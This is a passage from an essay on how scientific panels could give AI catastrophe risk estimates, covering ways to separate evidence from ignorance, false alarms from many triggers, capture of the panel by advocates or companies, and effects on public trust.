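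An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence, with 25% of the weight for catastrophe and 75% against. Another could give the same answer with 0.1% for, 0.3% against, and 99.6% assigned to ignorance. The second expert would probably learn much more from further research. Lohn's method still involves guesswork, since the 99.6% is itself an estimate, and a government still needs a single figure or a range to compare with the cost of a precaution. But its two questions take only a few minutes, and the answers would help the government decide whether to pay for research before deciding on the precaution.

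### False alarms, capture and trust

Triggers could cause false alarms because there are many of them. If a panel sets ten independent triggers, and each has a 5% chance a year of going off for no good reason, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. The first response to a trigger should therefore be modest, such as a new review within a month. Burdensome restrictions should require more than one kind of evidence and should expire unless someone renews them. Triggers that lower concern matter just as much, because without them each scare would add another permanent rule.

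Advocates could also capture a panel that sets out to include them. People who volunteer for discussions of AI risk can hold extreme views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 attendees surveyed before and after the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave a median estimate afterwards of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded. Companies have more money than campaigners and just as much reason to send people. An academy could let each side nominate several experts from the other side, then choose from those names itself, which would favour experts whom their opponents respect. Most panel members should have no public position on the claim.

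Critics similarly suspect that process rules are the first step towards heavy regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is mostly fair, though a regulator with a large staff and many incident reports may look for reasons to use them.

The possible loss of public trust is the hardest objection to answer because there is so little evidence about it. A panel that publishes a 4% estimate may be ridiculed when nothing happens, as NASA was after the Arctic ozone hole failed to appear in 1992. Published dissent might also make a panel look confused. But critics have often damaged an academy by exposing disagreements it tried to hide, and publishing the disagreements would prevent that. Before changing its rules, an academy could test the effect on trust by giving some readers a report with the estimates and dissents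 and others the usual agreed text, then asking both groups a year later how much they trust the academy.
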